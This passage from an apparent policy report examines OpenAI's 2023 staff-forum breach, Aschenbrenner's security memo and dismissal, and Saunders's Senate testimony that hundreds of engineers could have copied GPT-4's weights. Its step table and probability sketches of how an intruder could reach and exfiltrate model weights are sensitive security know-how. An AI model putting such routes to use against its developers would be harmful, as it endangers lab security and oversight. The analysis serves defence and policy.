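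Kramer took slightly more data from Disney's Slack than the weight file of a very large model would hold. Disney began investigating in July, after he had announced the theft, which suggests that the size of the transfer was not enough to expose him in May. But Slack is an outside service that employees can reach from many places, and a company can put much tighter limits on machines that hold weights.

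The two cases suggest that the consequences of a message theft depend heavily on the thief. A state service with time and staff kept searching Microsoft's emails for ways in, while Kramer, a lone thief with a huge archive, tried threats and then gave it away. If OpenAI's executives were right about their hacker, he was more like Kramer. But Kramer had pretended to belong to a Russian group, which shows that an intruder's apparent identity can be wrong.

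### From the forum to the weights

For the theft of messages in 2023 to become a theft of weights, each of the following would have had to happen.

| Step | What the public record shows |
| --- | --- |
| The intruder copies staff messages | OpenAI confirms an incident; two anonymous sources say the hacker took details from a staff forum |
| The messages contain a useful lead, such as a password or the name of a system | Nothing either way |
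| The lead gets the intruder into systems that hold weights | The same two sources say the hacker did not get into the systems that build and house the AI |
| The intruder can open and copy the weight file | OpenAI has published no outside test of these controls from the time |
| The copy leaves before anyone stops it | Altman told senators that OpenAI had controls to prevent and monitor exfiltration, but gave no details |

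Some leads are much more useful than others. A password stops working once the company changes it, and it may be useless without the employee's security key. The name of a system or of the person who runs it stays useful for longer but does not give access on its own. Technical discussion might help by revealing the architecture that the weights fit.

A state would find the first step at least as easy as a lone hacker did, and it could keep trying after repeated failures at the later steps. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance at each of the four later steps. A single attempt would succeed one time in 16, but ten independent attempts would have almost a 50 percent chance of at least one success. By RAND's figures, the most capable countries could easily make ten attempts in a year, though they have many other targets.

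Real attempts are related, however, because they face the same defences. Most remote attacks will fail at the same point if the weights are on a network with no outside connection, while most attacks that capture a login will succeed if any researcher's login can open the file. The overall risk therefore depends mostly on the defences around the weights, and the forum break-in is evidence about that risk only as far as the forum shared those defences.

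The forum and the weight servers probably shared some defences. The same company probably issued the logins for both, and the same executives decided how much to spend on security. If one ordinary password had opened both, the breach would have been very strong evidence that the weights were at risk. But the two systems also have to work differently, because nearly everyone in a company needs the messaging system, often from a laptop or a phone, while only a few people need to copy weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. A thief could get into that company's forum fairly easily and still have great difficulty reaching its weights.

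The sources say the hacker did not reach the AI systems, but this is limited evidence that the weights were secure, because he may not have tried. He may have been curious only about the forum, or OpenAI may have closed the hole before he could look around. Only if he tried and failed did the breach test the defences around the weights. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, gave much more direct evidence in his 2024 Senate testimony about access to GPT-4.

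### The breach on RAND's scales

If the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual with no state behind him, he most likely belongs in OC1 or OC2, the classes for lone attackers, whom ISL1 and ISL2 are supposed to stop. OpenAI therefore probably protected its forum below ISL2 in early 2023, although this is an inference from the press account and not a rating by RAND. One successful breach doesn't prove it, because even a system that meets a level is only "likely" to stop the attackers that level covers.

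The forum, where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, also sounds like the ISL1 stage of Dr Chen's story, in which one working login exposes every team's secrets. At ISL2, a stolen account would have revealed only what that employee needed to know. But nobody has said how many people could read the forum or whether OpenAI kept its most sensitive projects out of it.

OpenAI's forum was probably not unusual, because RAND's levels for insights came out three years later and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe need-to-know sharing as a departure from many organisations' open culture. But they class ISL2 as good ordinary practice that places little burden on research, and most of its measures were well known in 2023.

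If the hacker was a private individual, as the executives believed, the immediate danger to national security was smaller, but OpenAI's defences were weaker than a breach by a state would have implied. A successful standard operation against the forum by a state service would have shown only that OpenAI fell short of ISL4, a level that requires measures far beyond ordinary corporate security.

None of this establishes a security level for the weights. Each insight level builds on the weight measures of the same number, so a company that falls short of SL2 also falls short of ISL2, but a company can miss ISL2 and still meet SL2. It can miss ISL2 because it lacks a basic protection that weights also need, such as multifactor login, or only because it lets all its researchers read each other's work. Lacking a basic protection would be a bad sign for the weights, while open access among researchers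 would be weak evidence about them. Which of these applied to OpenAI depends on how the hacker got in, which the company has not disclosed.

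## Mid-2023 to April 2024: the security memo and the dismissal

When OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, it told staff that he had leaked information. He says he would have received only a warning if OpenAI had not already warned him for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his departure. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, and neither side has published the documents that would settle the matter.

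Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. He then worked for the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. At OpenAI he joined the superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023. The team was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people, because the existing method relies on human raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. He seems to have taken up security on his own initiative, as guarding the company's network was not part of the team's work.

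### Aschenbrenner's account

Most of what the public knows about the security memo comes from Patel's June 2024 interview with Aschenbrenner, which launched Aschenbrenner's essay series and investment firm. Patel introduced him as a friend but also raised a possible defence of OpenAI.

Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He gave it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom told him it was helpful. A "major security incident" a few weeks later prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members.

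Nobody has published the memo, but his other remarks in the interview probably reflect its reasoning. He was not very worried about the weights of GPT-4. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, by about 2027. He thought defences against Chinese espionage would take so long to build that companies had to start at once. In the meantime, he thought people underrated the algorithmic secrets. He reckoned that a few years' lead in methods could be worth having a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger. At the eight-month halving rate that RAND later cited, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a cluster about 23 times larger, and a hundredfold advantage would take almost four and a half years.

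The claim that a determined foreign state could steal from OpenAI was not unusual. RAND's 2024 report said much the same of any model connected to the internet. The word "egregiously" is easier to dispute, because it implies that OpenAI lacked even ordinary protections. Aschenbrenner complained that the company called security its top priority but would not put serious resources into it or accept trade-offs for basic measures. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Both could be right, since a company can invest in security for years and still leave obvious gaps. Neither man gave an example of a measure that OpenAI had adopted or refused.

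Aschenbrenner said he learned within days of sending the memo to the board that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy about it. The board had apparently pressed them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He conceded that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

In November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and nearly all the employees signed a letter calling on the directors to resign. Aschenbrenner did not sign, though he said he was pressured to. He thought the directors had lost too much trust to stay, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. Altman returned within days. Aschenbrenner also pressed the leadership to keep its public commitments, and asked whether building AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments was consistent with OpenAI's mission. OpenAI still promoted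 him a few months before it dismissed him, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, warmly supported the promotion.

The dismissal began with a conversation with a lawyer. He took it for a chat, but it quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how much security AGI would need and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked about his loyalty and that of the superalignment team, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI then talked to some of his colleagues, searched the digital records of his time at the company and told him he was fired.

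### The preparedness document

When Aschenbrenner and others pressed OpenAI to say what he had leaked, it named a document he had written the previous year about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the path to AGI. He had shared this document, which is separate from the security memo, with three outside researchers for comments.

He described it as a day's work, in a Google Doc that he shared openly from his OpenAI account. He checked it for sensitive material before sending it and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides remained, but people outside the company could not open it. He said that sharing safety ideas with outsiders in this way was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time.

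Aschenbrenner asked which part was confidential. In his paraphrase, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He did not think this was secret, because OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment project four years, until 2027, when it announced the team. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* attributes the four-year goal to a preparedness document that OpenAI had published, but in the interview Aschenbrenner attributed it to the superalignment announcement.

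The public goal and the confidential line are close but not identical. A company can aim to solve a research problem in four years without planning on AGI arriving by then, though many readers would have guessed the plan from the goal. The rest of the line sounds like a complaint that OpenAI had no timetable for getting ready, which would embarrass the company more than help a competitor. If this was the most sensitive passage, a rival would have learned almost nothing from the document about building a model.

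That judgement rests on Aschenbrenner's description, though, because nobody has published the document either. Companies also don't usually let each employee decide what is confidential. Removing the reference to the cluster showed that he was careful, but also that he knew the draft had contained something sensitive.

By his account, OpenAI also made lesser complaints. It called him unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document. It also objected to his discussing policy with outsiders, including someone at a think tank whom he had told that AGI would become a government project. He regarded such conversations as well within the company's norms, and said that a few dozen former colleagues, whom he did not name, had since reacted to the case with disbelief.

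The dismissal came just before his cliff, the date when an employee first becomes entitled to shares. OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement, but he refused. His refusal suggests that he believes his own account, though he was also about to publish essays and open an investment firm, both of which depended on his freedom to talk about AI companies.

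### Other accounts of the dismissal

In April 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, cited one person with knowledge of the situation in first reporting that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov was a researcher who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. The reporters could not establish what either man had allegedly leaked. They described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to oust Altman, and noted that Altman had regained his board seat only the month before. Silicon UK, relaying the same report, adds that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

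OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment when Aschenbrenner told his side in June. It responded a month later in the New York Times article that revealed the 2023 breach, which The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. Bourgeois, the company's spokesperson, said OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, "and this did not lead to his separation", but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. Aschenbrenner argued that his dismissal had been politically motivated.

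Goldman (2025) gives the fullest outside portrait of Aschenbrenner in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, based on conversations with more than a dozen friends, former colleagues, investors and others. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, admired his readiness to act. Aaronson's proposal for marking ChatGPT's output as machine-made had stalled, and Aschenbrenner immediately offered to push it through. A current OpenAI researcher recalled his willingness to anger senior people "to a degree I found alarming", and a former employee called him a bit abrasive. These descriptions fit his own admission that he had ruffled feathers, and they make it easier to believe that managers had several reasons for wanting him gone.

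Several researchers also told Goldman about a holiday party at which Aschenbrenner supposedly told Alexandr Wang how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) OpenAI had. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Two people said they had overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied through spokespeople that the exchange took place. Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false" and said that Aschenbrenner often discussed AI trends using public information.

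Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with his dismissal. Given when he worked there, the party was probably in December 2023, four months before OpenAI fired him. If the story is true, he was careless with a number that OpenAI would presumably have guarded more closely than the year 2027, but the company did not use it against him. Managers may never have heard about it. Or people at OpenAI may have talked loosely without being punished, which would support what he says about the company's norms, even though the listeners were taken aback. The story is weak evidence because its witnesses are anonymous and there are two denials.

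### Did the memo turn a warning into a dismissal?

Aschenbrenner first called the memo a major reason for his dismissal. When Patel asked whether he meant sending it to the board, he said he meant the warning he had received for it. He later said OpenAI had given this warning as "the reason this is a firing and not a warning".

Retellings often omit this detail. Transformer reported in its headline that Aschenbrenner was fired for raising security concerns to the board, and Goldman writes that Aschenbrenner considered the memo the real reason. In his own most careful account, OpenAI accused him over the preparedness document, and the earlier warning determined the punishment.

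OpenAI's wording is compatible with this. Bourgeois may have meant only that the company did not fire him for his opinions about security, or that the alleged leak was the formal ground, which he also says. Her statement contradicts his account only if she meant that the memo and the warning made no difference, though most readers would probably take it that way. She did not mention a warning in the remarks the Times quoted. According to Goldman's summary, OpenAI also disputed his claims about the circumstances of his departure, which goes further than the words "about our work".

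If both statements are literally true, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for the leak but treated him more harshly because he had taken a security problem to the directors. Patel suggested that the company could defend this by saying he had gone outside the chain of command, then pointed out that overseeing the company's mission was the board's job. A company may reasonably expect staff to go to their managers before the board. But Aschenbrenner says that he had already shown the memo to members of the leadership, and that the incident occurred before he took it to the board.

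OpenAI might have dismissed Aschenbrenner even without the warning. It dismissed Izmailov at about the same time on the same kind of charge, and nobody has reported that he had written to the board about security. If Izmailov had a clean record and had shared something equally minor, OpenAI evidently did not need a previous warning to fire someone, but if his alleged leak was much more serious, the two cases are not comparable. The promotion also weakens the theory if it came after the warning, because the leadership would then have promoted a man it supposedly held a grudge against. Aschenbrenner did not say which came first.

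The lawyer's questions suggest otherwise. An investigator looking for a leak would ask about contacts with outsiders, and perhaps about the board crisis, since much about it had reached the press. The investigator would have less obvious reason to ask for an employee's opinion on the right level of security for AGI, or for an assurance that his team was loyal. Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI found the preparedness document only while going through his files, after it had begun to question him. If so, that document did not start the investigation, and OpenAI has never said what did. The questions about loyalty are at least as consistent with a dismissal over his conduct in November 2023 as with one over the memo.

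A few documents would probably decide the matter:

- the HR warning, which should record whether OpenAI objected to his writing to the board, to his tone or to something in the memo, and what it threatened to do next time
- the dismissal letter and any notes of the final meeting, since "they said" could refer to a formal statement of reasons or to a remark by one person in the room
- the opening pages of the investigation file, to establish whether OpenAI was tracing a known leak or had started with Aschenbrenner himself
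- the preparedness document as the three researchers received it, together with the confidentiality rules then in force
- records of how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared comparable material, beginning with Izmailov

OpenAI has an ordinary reason not to publish personnel files. Aschenbrenner is freer to release his, since California entitles former employees to copies of many of their personnel records. The warning itself would be the most useful document he could release.

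OpenAI issued a broader denial in October 2026, after dismissing three more safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", it wrote. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement. Taken literally, the denial covers 2024 too. But it can be read as narrowly as Bourgeois's sentence, since a company can fire someone for a leak and still choose that penalty partly because of an earlier dispute.

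The later case also began with contacts between OpenAI's safety researchers and outsiders. Korbak wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, suggests that Aschenbrenner's case may have influenced this one, since Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him its reason explicitly, and the company looked worse for it. That is speculation, and the accusations in 2026 were graver. According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Aschenbrenner,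 by contrast, had left his document in a company account, where OpenAI could find it. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property.

### An incident that does not fit the dates

His story also has a timing problem. Neither side has published his start date, but the other dates narrow it down.

| When | Event | Basis for the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | A hacker enters OpenAI's messaging systems | The Times's two anonymous sources |
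| April 2023 | Executives tell the staff | The same sources |
| Probably April to July 2023 | Aschenbrenner joins OpenAI | Inference from his equity cliff and the launch of his team |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces the superalignment team | The company's announcement |
| About September 2023 | He writes the preparedness document | His estimate of "a couple of months" after the announcement |
| 2023, month unknown | He writes the security memo; a "major security incident" follows a few weeks later | His account |
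| April 2024 | OpenAI dismisses him | The Information |

He said he left right before his vesting cliff, which companies usually set at one year. If OpenAI did the same, he cannot have started before April 2023. Patel also described him as part of the initial superalignment team. Both points are consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had dealt with the breach and told the board before he joined.

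He can therefore hardly have written a memo at OpenAI a few weeks before the 2023 breach. Yet the Times reported that he had alluded to that breach on the podcast. It also reported that he sent the board a memo after the breach, which would be true of any memo he sent if he joined OpenAI later. His own account is harder to reconcile with a later arrival, because it puts the memo first, then the incident, and then the message to the directors.

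There may have been a second incident. That would fit everything Aschenbrenner said, and it would mean the Times matched his remark to the wrong event. It would also mean that OpenAI had two serious security failures in 2023 and that the public has heard about only one. But no other source has reported a second incident, and "major" is Aschenbrenner's own description.

Alternatively, he may have told the story loosely. Executives had told the whole staff about the breach in April, so a newcomer might have heard about it from colleagues after drafting his memo. A year later, in a four-hour conversation, he might have confused when he learned of the breach with when it happened. This explanation makes it less clear why the news would have led him to go to the board, which already knew.

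According to a footnote now attached to the transcript's sentence about the incident, an item previously linked there "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote does not identify the right incident. If the link dated from the day the transcript was published, it cannot have led to the Times article, which appeared a month later. If the link was added afterwards and did lead to that article, the correction would rule out the 2023 breach as the incident he meant and make a second incident very likely. An archived copy of the page might show when the link was added and where it led.

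For now, a separate incident seems slightly more likely than a muddled memory, because he described the order of events quite specifically and would otherwise have to be wrong about it. His claim about the dismissal depends on whether the memo reached the directors and HR punished him for it, not on what prompted him to send it.

### Espionage and nationality

Aschenbrenner says an HR employee told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He is the only source for this. He did not name the employee, and Bourgeois did not address the remark in the comments the Times quoted.

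Outsiders can't know what the employee was reacting to without seeing the memo. The Times described its subject as theft by "the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries", which refers to states rather than colleagues. The worry was plausible. The same article mentioned that Microsoft's president had testified the month before about Chinese hackers who had used his company's systems to attack federal networks. The reported remark was unfair if Aschenbrenner wrote only about governments. But if he wrote that OpenAI should distrust its Chinese employees, HR had good reason to object, though it could have done so without dismissing the threat.

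The Times reported that federal and California law forbid OpenAI from keeping people out of jobs because of their nationality. Policy researchers had warned that excluding foreign talent from American projects could seriously slow AI progress, and by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Knight told the paper, "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology." He acknowledged that this brought some risks, which the company needed to "figure out".

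This would be a good answer if Aschenbrenner had proposed excluding foreigners, but nothing in the public record indicates that he did. Such a rule might well have excluded him too. His published complaint was that OpenAI protected its secrets too weakly against anyone working for a foreign state, who could be an American in debt as easily as a Chinese citizen with relatives in China.

Employers have many legal ways to address that risk, since they can apply most of RAND's measures against insider threats to all employees equally. American law also makes an exception for jobs that require a federal security clearance, but there is no evidence that OpenAI's ordinary research jobs required one in 2023.

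Equal rules do not fully solve the problem. A foreign service can threaten an employee's family much more easily if the family lives within its reach, so some employees face more pressure than others through no fault of their own. A company can offer those employees confidential help and make it safe for them to report being approached. They are less likely to come forward if they expect the company to treat them as suspects, or if its HR department considers the whole subject racist.

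## June to December 2024: the events become public

On 4 June 2024 Patel published his interview with Aschenbrenner, and Aschenbrenner put his essay series, *Situational Awareness*, online. Together they made an internal complaint about OpenAI public and extended it to every leading AI company. The New York Times revealed the breach a month later, and members of Congress wrote to Altman over the summer. In September another former employee told the Senate under oath that hundreds of people at OpenAI could have stolen GPT-4.

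### Locking down the labs

In a chapter called "Lock Down the Labs", Aschenbrenner extended the complaint in his security memo to the leading American AI companies. He thought algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately, because researchers were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI. He expected weights to matter most a few years later, once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could then run many copies of it to speed up a rival programme. He predicted that without drastic changes the companies would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

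His proposals resembled RAND's SL5. He wanted data centres to be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and staff to have security clearances and work in shielded rooms. He thought companies could not do this without government help.

He responded to the objection that better security would slow research. A company that accepted a 10 percent slowdown, he argued, would fall behind rivals that didn't. But if every American company accepted it, the country would progress at 90 percent of its pace and keep all of that progress as a lead over China, whereas with poor security it would keep no lead. This comparison holds only if nearly everything would be stolen. If a spy would get only a few discussion threads, late and out of context, strict compartments might prevent more research than they protect.

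The essay contains little inside evidence about OpenAI. Its best-documented example is Google DeepMind, which had just published a scale of security levels and, as Aschenbrenner read it, had placed itself at the bottom.

Aschenbrenner's essay brought talk of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence into the mainstream, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might secure such research. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project for AGI. The 2025 report also goes further than Aschenbrenner did, calling all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Outsiders cannot check that judgement. Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in June 2026 without public proof either way. This is only weak evidence against him, because an intelligence service that had succeeded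 would have kept quiet about it.

### Which letters asked about theft

Also on 4 June, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked companies to let staff take concerns about risk to the board, regulators and independent experts without retaliation. They did not mention theft or foreign states. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, later attached it to his Senate statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024).

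Under those principles, OpenAI could hardly have given Aschenbrenner a warning for sending his memo to directors. They would have protected him less for sharing the preparedness document, because he did so to get comments, not to report a problem. The signatories also wanted protection for employees who publish confidential information after other channels have failed. This is in tension with the security measures Aschenbrenner wanted, since an insider threat programme exists partly to stop staff from releasing secrets on their own judgement. The letter eased the conflict by exempting trade secrets from what employees could reveal through the ordinary channels.

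Members of Congress sent Altman three letters that summer, one of which dealt with theft. Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King signed that letter on 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024). They cited the Times report of the breach and asked what protocols OpenAI had, or planned, to keep "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. They also asked whether employees could raise cybersecurity concerns, how the company dealt with such concerns, and whether anyone had raised any.

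OpenAI had in effect already answered the last of these when Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner raised. None of the 12 numbered questions was about the breach itself. The senators did not ask how the hacker got in, how long he stayed or why OpenAI had not told the FBI, although a congressional letter was one of the few ways to get those facts on the record.

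Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. NDTV reported that he promised "rigorous safety protocols", told the senators that employees had ways to raise concerns, and pointed to a new safety and security committee that was reviewing the company's processes. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan quoted more of his reply in their letter of 8 August, also published by the U.S. Senate (2024). In March 2024 OpenAI had opened an "Integrity Line" for anonymous reports, including about AI safety. Its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and said staff could report to government agencies.

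These answers about procedure were relevant, but the hotline did not yet exist when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo in 2023. Neither NDTV nor the two legislators described what Kwon wrote about theft by foreign states.

Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used it. Their other questions concerned safety reviews and Altman's financial interests. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote on 1 August about agreements that might stop employees from talking to regulators. He asked how many requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities. A full answer might have revealed whether anyone had tried to report the breach, but Grassley did not ask about the breach itself or about security.

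On 23 August, Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's policy staff, raised the breach in a letter to California's leaders supporting SB 1047. The state bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety and security protocols, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) contrasted the "strict internal security controls" that Altman had described to the Senate with the breach and other, unspecified security concerns inside the company.

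They also wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague "in part" for raising security concerns. That is closer to Aschenbrenner's most careful account than many press versions are, but it adds little independent support, because they did not explain how they knew and Saunders had resigned two months before the dismissal.

### "Me or hundreds of other engineers"

Saunders gave much more specific evidence to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September 2024. He had spent three years at OpenAI, on the team that became the superalignment team. He testified that while he was there, "there were long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

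Saunders's account bears on the safety of the weights far more directly than the 2023 breach does, because he was describing the defences around the models themselves. The hacker reportedly reached a discussion forum, and drawing conclusions about the weights from that means guessing how many defences the two shared. If Saunders was right, the company's controls would not have stopped someone who already had an engineer's access from opening and copying the weights, the step that matters most.

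He gave no dates, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and he resigned in February 2024, so at least part of the exposure must fall within those 18 months. During that time, GPT-4 was first OpenAI's newest unreleased model and then its flagship product. The same period includes the breach, Altman's assurances to the Senate and the White House pledge to protect unreleased weights, though the vulnerabilities may not have lasted throughout it.

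OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so "hundreds" of engineers would have been a large part of its workforce. RAND suggested that no more than 20 people should be able to copy a model's weights. Giving more people access increases the risk from outsiders as well as insiders, because an outsider can steal an employee's login. If, for example, a hacker had a 1 percent chance of capturing any particular person's login, the chance of getting at least one useful login would be about 18 percent if 20 people had access and about 95 percent if 300 did. The hacker would still have to find the vulnerability and get a very large file out, but an engineer who had been recruited or blackmailed might reveal where the vulnerability was.

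On RAND's scale, SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop insiders. A company where hundreds of engineers could get around the controls on its best model does not meet that level. The problem was probably not unique to OpenAI, since RAND's 2024 report found much the same gap in access controls across frontier companies.

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) is a lightly edited record of the hearing. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, put the witnesses under oath, so a deliberate lie would have been a crime. When he testified, Saunders said "employees" where his written statement has "engineers". "Employees" could include people with no technical role, but he may just have varied the word as he read.

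The testimony is nevertheless one former employee's account. Saunders did not describe the vulnerabilities, and "bypass access controls" could mean anything from opening a badly configured storage folder to combining several obscure flaws. As a researcher outside the security team, he was in a good position to know what he could access, but he may not have known whether copying it would have set off an alarm. He did not claim that anyone had stolen anything. No independent investigator has published a check of his account, and the senators did not ask him for dates or details.

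He had also resigned in protest and was arguing for regulation, so he had reason to emphasise the company's failures. But his claim is specific enough that OpenAI could disprove it with access records if it were false, and he made it in front of people who could have exposed a serious exaggeration.

Jan Leike, who had managed Saunders and co-led the superalignment team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that OpenAI should devote much more of its effort to security, among other subjects. Blumenthal read the passage aloud and Saunders endorsed it. Leike's statement supports Saunders's claim that OpenAI did not give security enough priority, but it does not show that engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

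Saunders attributed the gaps to OpenAI's goal of "maintaining research velocity". He said the company was reluctant to adopt security measures that would make more work for researchers or slow them down. RAND expected this conflict between security and research speed at SL3. Saunders's account also fits Aschenbrenner's complaint that the company would not accept trade-offs for basic security.

He thought the eventual danger was a standoff between states. A foreign government might steal an advanced system before its developer understood what it could do, and each country would then fear that the other might use it. Hendrix quotes him as saying, "I don't think you can have a lead without being really careful about security."

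### What OpenAI said about its security

OpenAI had begun to publish its plans before Aschenbrenner went public. On 3 May 2024 it released OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which proposed six measures to complement existing controls. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists them:

- trusted computing for AI chips, which extends hardware protections such as encryption to the processors that run a model
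- isolation of networks and of different customers' systems from one another
- better physical and operational security in data centres
- audit and compliance programmes designed for AI
- the use of AI in cyber defence
- resilience, backed by continuous security research

Several of these resemble RAND's measures for SL3 and SL4, so OpenAI evidently understood that ordinary corporate security would not be enough for the models it expected to build. But most were measures OpenAI wanted developed, some across the industry, so they are weak evidence of how well it protected GPT-4 at the time.

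On 5 June, OpenAI published a second post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which gave "high-level details" of the defences it said it already used on the supercomputers that train its models. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024) summarises these as identity checks, access based on job role, secure networking, protection for the process that tests and installs new code, and several layers of controls around the model weights. The system ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI hoped the description would help other AI companies protect their own systems.

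The post appeared a day after the interview, the essay and the open letter. OpenAI may have rushed it out in response, though a technical description usually takes longer than a day to write and approve. The post doesn't contradict Saunders, because he left in February and OpenAI could have fixed vulnerabilities in the four months since. He had also said that access controls existed but engineers could bypass them, so a list of controls can't establish whether they worked, and an outside test would have been more useful evidence.

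Knight's claim that OpenAI "started investing in security years before ChatGPT" has the same weakness. It describes spending, while Saunders was describing results over some of the same years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than a year and a half after Saunders joined the company.

OpenAI also changed who oversaw security. In May 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee to explore how to handle the risks of future technologies, according to The Star's copy of the Times article. In June it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to the board and the committee. Until February he had led both the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects American government networks, and the military's Cyber Command. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024) notes that he was the command's longest-serving head.

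Few people know more about how states steal secrets from networks than Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director who joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. His appointment is good evidence that OpenAI took state espionage seriously by then, but board members don't run a company's security themselves, so the benefit depended on whether management acted on his advice. His NSA background also worried some critics. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, called the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights.

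In September, a day before Saunders testified, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent and no longer include Altman. It also said it would strengthen its round-the-clock security team and compartmentalise internal information more strictly, the measure that best addresses a theft like the one in 2023.

OpenAI confirmed a little more about the breach than the first reports suggested. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024), the company said that the hacker was a private individual without government affiliation and that the breach had not affected any source code repositories. This is firmer than the "no known ties" of the Times's sources, but it is a paraphrase, and the same article wrongly calls Aschenbrenner a former board member. It is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had ruled out a foreign government.

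Silicon UK quotes a fuller statement from Bourgeois that is relevant to the puzzle over dates in Aschenbrenner's story. She disputed his "characterisations of our security, notably this incident", meaning the breach. OpenAI apparently took the "major security incident" mentioned on the podcast to be the 2023 breach, which is weak evidence against the theory that there was another incident. But she was answering a newspaper that had already connected the two, and she may simply have accepted that connection.

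### Whether companies act on the dangers they describe

People pessimistic about AI risk saw the episode as evidence about companies' behaviour more than about one hacker. Saunders and Kokotajlo made this argument in their SB 1047 letter. They cited the companies' own warnings, including Altman's remark that the worst outcome for AI could be "lights out for all of us", and then listed conduct they thought did not fit such a warning. They said OpenAI had suffered the breach while claiming strict controls, fired a colleague partly over security concerns, and allowed the release of GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. It had also threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares unless they promised never to criticise it.

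They wrote that these incidents had not caused a catastrophe "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". On this view, the lack of harm is not evidence that the safeguards were strong. If the same habits persist until a dangerous model exists, the same kind of failure could do enormous harm. They concluded that the public should not rely on voluntary promises and that California should pass the bill.

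The argument is right that luck with a weak model is poor evidence that a company could protect a strong one. But a company might reasonably protect a model according to how dangerous it is, spending little while theft would do little harm and much more later. In that case, its conduct in 2023 would not predict its conduct in 2027. The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly a company can improve its security once it sees the danger. RAND thought the defences for SL5 might take around five years to develop and install, which favours starting early.

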